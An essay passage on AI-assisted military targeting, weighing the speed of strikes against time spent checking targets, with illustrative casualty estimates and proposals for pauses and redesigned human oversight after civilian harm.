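The argument for speed is strongest when the enemy controls the timing. A launcher that survives another hour may fire at a city, and Balis and O'Neill make a similar case for automated missile defence. The argument is weaker for a fixed building. Suppose an hour's check would catch every mistaken identification.

| | Launcher preparing to fire | Fixed building |
|---|---|---|
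| Expected deaths from waiting an hour | 30% chance that it fires × 5 deaths = 1.5 | Close to 0 |
| Expected deaths from skipping the check | 2% chance of a mistake × 3 deaths = 0.06 | 1 in 500 chance of a mistake × 150 deaths = 0.3 |

With these invented numbers, waiting causes far more deaths than it prevents in the first case but saves lives in the second, even though mistakes about buildings are ten times rarer. The comparison counts every death equally, which some commanders would not accept. The result for the building would change only if the delay did serious harm, as it can when a headquarters is likely to empty as soon as the first bombs fall. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and a slower start might have given him time to leave. But the need for surprise is a reason to check such buildings before the first day rather than skip the check.

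Speed could also protect civilians if staff spent the time saved on checking targets. Suppose a staff has 100 working hours a day, and software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to ten minutes. The staff could then prepare 600 targets a day instead of 50. Or it could prepare 300, still six times as many as before, and spend another ten minutes checking each one. Software can also speed up the check itself, as Maven did with the shepherd in the drone video.

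How a force uses the saved time depends on what its leaders ask for. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. This is evidence against the claim that hitting 13,000 targets quickly would end the war quickly, though nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone.

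Critics of the current pace propose different remedies. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a required pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. After Minab, such a rule could have stopped other strikes that relied on old records while investigators looked for the cause. If the rule had covered every use of Maven, it would also have stopped strikes on launchers, and an enemy could try to trigger a pause by placing civilians near a target. A pause limited to fixed targets with outdated records would have avoided most of these problems.

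Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He proposes a redesign in which governments agree in advance which judgements must remain human, and use the same AI technology to improve oversight. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still turn a needed ally or a local community against the force that made it. Faster software can give the policy adviser more information, but the adviser still needs time to think about it. For most buildings, that time is available before the war starts.
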